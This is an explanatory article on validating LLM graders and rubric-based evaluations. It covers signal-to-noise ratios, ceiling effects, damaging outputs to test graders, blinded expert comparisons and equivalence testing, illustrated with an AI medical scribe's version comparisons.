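To show a real difference between versions, a pass rate must also change by more than it would by chance. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI studied this for whole benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* (2025). They defined signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average. They defined noise as how much one model's score varies over its last few training checkpoints, relative to that model's average. The ratio of signal to noise was a good predictor of how often a benchmark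 ranked small models in the same order as larger models trained on the same data (a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios predicted the larger models' order more reliably than using the whole exam.

Noise is the typical change in a criterion's pass rate between two runs of the same version. A product team can measure it by running one version twice on the same cases. In this invented example, a team compares its current version with one that it deliberately weakened.

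| Criterion | Current version | Weakened version | Gap (points) | Noise (points) | Gap ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the drug's dose | 90% | 60% | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Says when to follow up | 70% | 62% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Is well organised | 50% | 50% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Records allergies | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Covers every topic discussed | 80% | 86% | −6 | 3 | −2 |

With equal weights, the current version scores 78% and the weakened one 71.6%, but nearly all of the gap comes from the criterion on giving the dose. If the next two versions both always give the dose, the rubric will do little to separate them. The criterion on organisation is the hardest of the five and doesn't separate the two versions at all. The weakened version scores higher on the last criterion, perhaps because it pads its notes, and someone should read the outputs before deciding whether the criterion or the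 grader is at fault. The allergy criterion is worth keeping to catch regressions, provided the grader fails notes that omit allergies.

The team has to measure discrimination, because language models are bad at guessing it. Every model in the *FoundationalASSIST* study did worse than chance at picking the more discriminating of two questions. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 models on reading questions and also found their direct predictions unreliable.

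Discrimination figures can help a team shorten its rubrics. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reproduced a ranking of 15 systems on financial tasks to their target accuracy with only 49 criteria when they chose the most informative ones, compared with 131 when they chose at random. But that ranking came from the same graders applying other criteria, so the result doesn't show that the shorter rubric agrees with experts. Even 15 systems were too few to estimate each criterion's discrimination well, and a simpler model that gave every criterion the same discrimination was preferable in five of six datasets. A team with seven versions should therefore calculate discrimination from individual outputs.

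These statistics can miss two problems. A grader that consistently rewards long answers can produce a high signal-to-noise ratio, because its bias is as steady as a real difference in quality. They also can't show that the rubric is missing a criterion. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which applies similar checks to search results, notes that a rubric can pass all of them and still miss aspects of relevance. It also found that one rubric was most precise for documents below the top ten, where accurate ranking matters less to a search engine.

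The ratio also depends on which versions the team includes. Hyperscribe's medians span 11.5 points over seven versions but only 0.5 over the last three. A ratio calculated on all seven would look excellent because of a single jump, but would be little help in choosing between versions 6 and 7.

### Grade outputs whose order is already known

If many outputs get the top score, they may all satisfy the rubric, or the grader may give top marks to almost anything. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several graders scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while a large Qwen model gave most solutions scores near 10. Since the solutions were the same, the Qwen model's high scores must have clustered because of the grader.

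When scores are near the maximum, a team can check whether the outputs are really that good or the grader is missing differences by having it grade outputs the team knows are worse. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro did this with multilingual graders in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (October 2026). The graders had first scored mostly human-written reference answers, and scores for translation and question answering averaged above 4.5 out of 5. The researchers then had three of their four graders score translations and summaries from real AI systems, many in African languages that the systems handle less well.

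| Grader | Mean, reference answers | Mean, system outputs | Standard deviation, reference answers | Standard deviation, system outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 4.35 | 3.68 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.42 | 3.35 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.31 | 3.32 | 0.72 | 1.18 |

The averages fell and the spread returned, so these graders don't give top marks to everything. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the scores bunched because of the reference answers, not because the graders couldn't tell answers apart.

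That conclusion is reasonable for large differences in quality, but it doesn't show that the graders could separate two good translations. The two sets also contained different texts, and the check did not compare the new scores with human ones, so some of the extra spread could be error. A wide spread doesn't guarantee accuracy. The fourth grader, Gemma 27B, gave reference answers to questions an average of only 2.29 under the simplest prompt. That average left plenty of room on the scale, but the scores were probably wrong.

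A product team can run a more sensitive test by damaging copies of its own outputs and comparing each copy's grade with the original's. The damage should vary in severity, such as removing one fact, then three, then a whole section. The mildest damage that the grader reliably marks down shows how small a difference it can detect. At Hyperscribe's prices, grading 200 notes at four levels of damage would cost about $140. The damage should also cover several types of error, since Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics caught some types far more often than others.

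A team can also weaken the system itself, for example by giving every step to a small model. The resulting mistakes are more natural than those made by editing finished outputs, but generating and grading a full version costs about $3,600. Using old releases costs less because the team already has their outputs, but it can't assume that an old release is worse. For instance, nobody has shown that Hyperscribe's version 1 was worse than its version 4.

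A grader that fails this test has a serious problem, but one that passes may still miss real changes, because the test includes only faults the team thought to introduce.

### Ask experts about the ties

Experts can notice differences that nobody anticipated. The team should show them two outputs for the same case, from adjacent versions and in random order, and ask which is better without telling them which version produced each one.

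Asking experts to compare outputs is probably better than asking them to fill in the rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys do both for AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had produced the answers at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys' comparisons matched the intended order closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, and did substantially better than their rubric scores.

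The sample should include many pairs that the grader tied, because those are where it is most likely to have missed a difference. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, every grader was right in more than 85% of the comparisons where it showed a clear preference, and most failures were ties. A grader built on Gemma, for example, tied on 44% of pairs and preferred the worse result in only 6%.

If experts really prefer the new version in 65% of the tied pairs, the team needs about 85 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 190 if they prefer it in 60%. Both figures exclude pairs that the experts consider equal. Reviewing 85 tied and 85 untied pairs would take about 51 hours at 18 minutes each and cost $5,100 at the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assumed. To estimate the preference over all cases, the team must then weight the two groups by how common they are. If 60% of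 all pairs are ties, a 65% preference among ties and a 52% preference among the rest make about 60% overall.

The experts should also give a reason for each choice, and the team should check whether a rubric criterion covers that reason. If no criterion does, the rubric has a gap. Otherwise, the expert can apply the criterion to both outputs by hand. If the expert passes one output and fails the other but the grader passed both, the grader has missed the difference. The team can also use these expert marks to estimate the grader's error rates for each version.

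A second LLM grader is a poor substitute for the experts because it can make the same mistakes as the first. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

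Experts may also overlook errors, such as a wrong dose in a fluent note, especially if they don't check the note against the transcript. An even split in their preferences can hide changes that cancel out, such as better plans and worse medication lists, so their reasons matter as much as the count.

### Test for equality before claiming it

Finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't show that they are equal, because a small test can miss a real difference. Before reporting "no change", the team should state the smallest difference its evaluation would reliably have detected.

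The minimum detectable difference varies widely between benchmarks. *Music I Care About* (2026), a music benchmark, estimates that with 15 questions it can detect a difference of 30 points between models, with 300 questions 6 points, and with 1,500 questions 2 points. Among the medical benchmarks in *MedHELM* (2025), the minimum ranges from 0.008 to 0.087. These figures allow for chance variation in the scores but not for a grader that shrinks real differences. If the grader's Youden's J is 0.6, a benchmark that can detect a 3-point difference in scores can only detect a quality difference of 5 points or more.

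To claim that two versions are equal, a team needs an equivalence test. It first declares a margin, the largest loss it would accept. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average case-by-case difference between the versions. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides, the test supports equality to within that margin at the usual 5% risk of error. The number of cases needed for an 80% chance of success, if the versions really are equal, is

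*n* = (2.49 × *s* / *m*)²

where *m* is the margin and *s* is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences. For yes/no verdicts, *s* is the square root of the share of cases on which the two versions get different verdicts.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used this test to check whether a compressed model that costs less to run is as good as the original, a problem much like Hyperscribe's. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but 9.1% of the answers had changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Showing that the two were equal to within 2 points would have taken 2,730 problems. Singh also found that none of 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original had a margin set in advance.

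The team has to choose its margin before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points for eight models with scores near the maximum, and also reported results at 3 and 7 points. Zhang and Yang calculated some of their margins from the data afterwards, and rightly describe these as differences they could rule out, not as proof of equality.

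Using both kinds of test gives three possible results: different, equal to within the margin, or inconclusive. Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons between Jev and the language models, with a margin of 5 points that they chose after the fact. Eight showed a difference, eight showed equality within the margin, and 11 were inconclusive. A report that mentioned only significant differences would not have distinguished the eight equal results from the 11 inconclusive ones.

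*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient test for a team that mainly wants to catch a decline. The test uses only the cases where the verdict changed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, a new version fails 60 that the old one passed and passes 40 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that bad would occur about 3% of the time, so the 2-point drop is probably real. A test that treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples would have missed it.

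Neither test can make up for a bad grader. A grader that gives everything the same score makes an equivalence test very easy to pass, because *s* is zero. The team should therefore run a version it knows to be worse through the same test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of language-model designs, included a control of this kind. All ten pairs of similar designs were equal to within a margin of 0.03 in prediction error, while a different design was clearly separated from the best of them, by 0.033. The measure could therefore detect a difference just above the margin. If a team's weakened version also passes as equal, the team has learned only that the grader can't tell the versions apart.

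### Compare the scores with what users do

The final check is to compare changes in the grader's scores with the changes users notice. Complaints are the easiest evidence to collect, but they come only from users who choose to write. Users' corrections are better evidence if the product records them. For an AI scribe, the team could measure how much of each note clinicians rewrite before signing it, and which sections they change.

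An A/B test gives the most convincing evidence and can also reveal faults that the benchmark doesn't cover, such as bad transcription or a confusing button. But it needs a lot of data. To detect a fall from 30% to 27% in the share of notes that clinicians substantially edit, the company would need about 3,600 notes per version, and more in practice because each clinician contributes many notes.

Errors that users don't notice also don't show up in their behaviour. A clinician who trusts the system may sign a note with a wrong dose, and the team would count that note as good because nobody corrected it. Fewer corrections could also mean that users have stopped checking. So a team shouldn't skip expert review even if its users seem satisfied.

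The team can write down a prediction before the release, such as "clinicians will edit fewer plans but the same number of medication lists". If edits to plans then fall while the pass rates for criteria about plans stay flat, the team knows to look for the fault in those criteria.

### From patterns to diagnoses

| Diagnosis | Scores of the two versions | Scores of outputs known to be worse | Blinded experts | What to do |
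|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real change | Equal to within a margin set in advance | Lower, even after slight damage | No overall preference in a large sample | Choose on cost or speed |
| Ceiling | Many top scores and ties at the top | Clearly lower | Agree that the tied outputs meet every criterion, but may still prefer one | Write harder criteria or add harder cases |
| Missing criteria | Flat at any level | Lower for some types of damage but not others | Prefer one version for reasons no criterion covers | Add criteria based on those reasons |
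| Failing grader | Flat, often with one very common score | Unchanged even when the damage breaks a criterion | Disagree with the grader about the same criteria | Reword the prompt or replace the grader |
| Too few cases | A wide interval that includes differences worth caring about | Lower on average, but with a wide interval | Too few judgments to tell | Add cases before deciding |

A ceiling is in a sense a special case of missing criteria, because harder requirements would leave room for scores to rise. But the distinction matters in practice. At a ceiling, the existing criteria work, but the outputs already meet nearly all of them. A rubric with gaps can miss important faults even when scores average 50%.

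More than one diagnosis can apply at once. A team should deal with a failing grader first, because the pass rates, the ties and the equivalence test all depend on its verdicts.

### Hyperscribe's last three versions

Hyperscribe's last three versions had median scores of 94.7%, 94.8% and 94.3%. Shah and colleagues report that the smaller models in version 6 caused no measurable loss of quality, but the published figures do not rule out a loss large enough to matter.

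A median doesn't change when the worst notes get worse. The first and third quartiles of versions 5 and 6 were also identical, at 81% and 100%, but every score in the bottom quarter could have dropped to zero without changing the median or either quartile. Only the standard deviation would have risen. It did rise slightly, from 27.9 points in version 5 to 28.3 in version 6 and 28.8 in version 7. The team doesn't report version 5's average, but if it was around 80%, a drop from 95% to zero in about eight notes per 1,000 would account for the whole increase. The increase could also be due to chance, since the figures have no confidence intervals.

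Ceiling compression is less of a problem for detecting declines than for detecting improvements, because a note that scores 100% can still lose points if a cheaper model omits something the rubric requires. But a note that exceeds the rubric's requirements can get worse without losing points, and at least a quarter of the notes had the top score.

The team probably already has enough scores for an equivalence test. If the difference between two versions' average scores on each case has a standard deviation of 20 points across cases, 823 cases are enough for a margin of about 1.7 points. In the worst case, where all of a patient's cases change together, the margin would be about 3 points. The team should test notes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models separately, because the cheaper models came from both companies and only one company's notes may have got worse.

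Passing that test would show that the scores are equal. To show that the notes are equally good, the team would also need evidence that its grader notices the kind of damage a smaller model does. The team could build a version that sends the difficult steps to smaller models as well, have experts confirm that its notes are worse, and check whether the scores fall. If they don't, the matching scores of versions 5 and 6 are little evidence that their notes are equally good.

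The expert comparison would take unusually little work for Hyperscribe because the system can log the output of every step. The team could feed the same inputs to the large and small models and find the cases where their outputs differ. Experts would only have to compare the notes from those cases, starting with the ones the grader scored equally. If the experts have no preference in a couple of hundred pairs, and the grader marks down the deliberately weakened version, the team can probably keep the saving without losing quality. If the experts prefer version 5, their reasons would show whether the rubrics lack a criterion or the grader is misapplying one.
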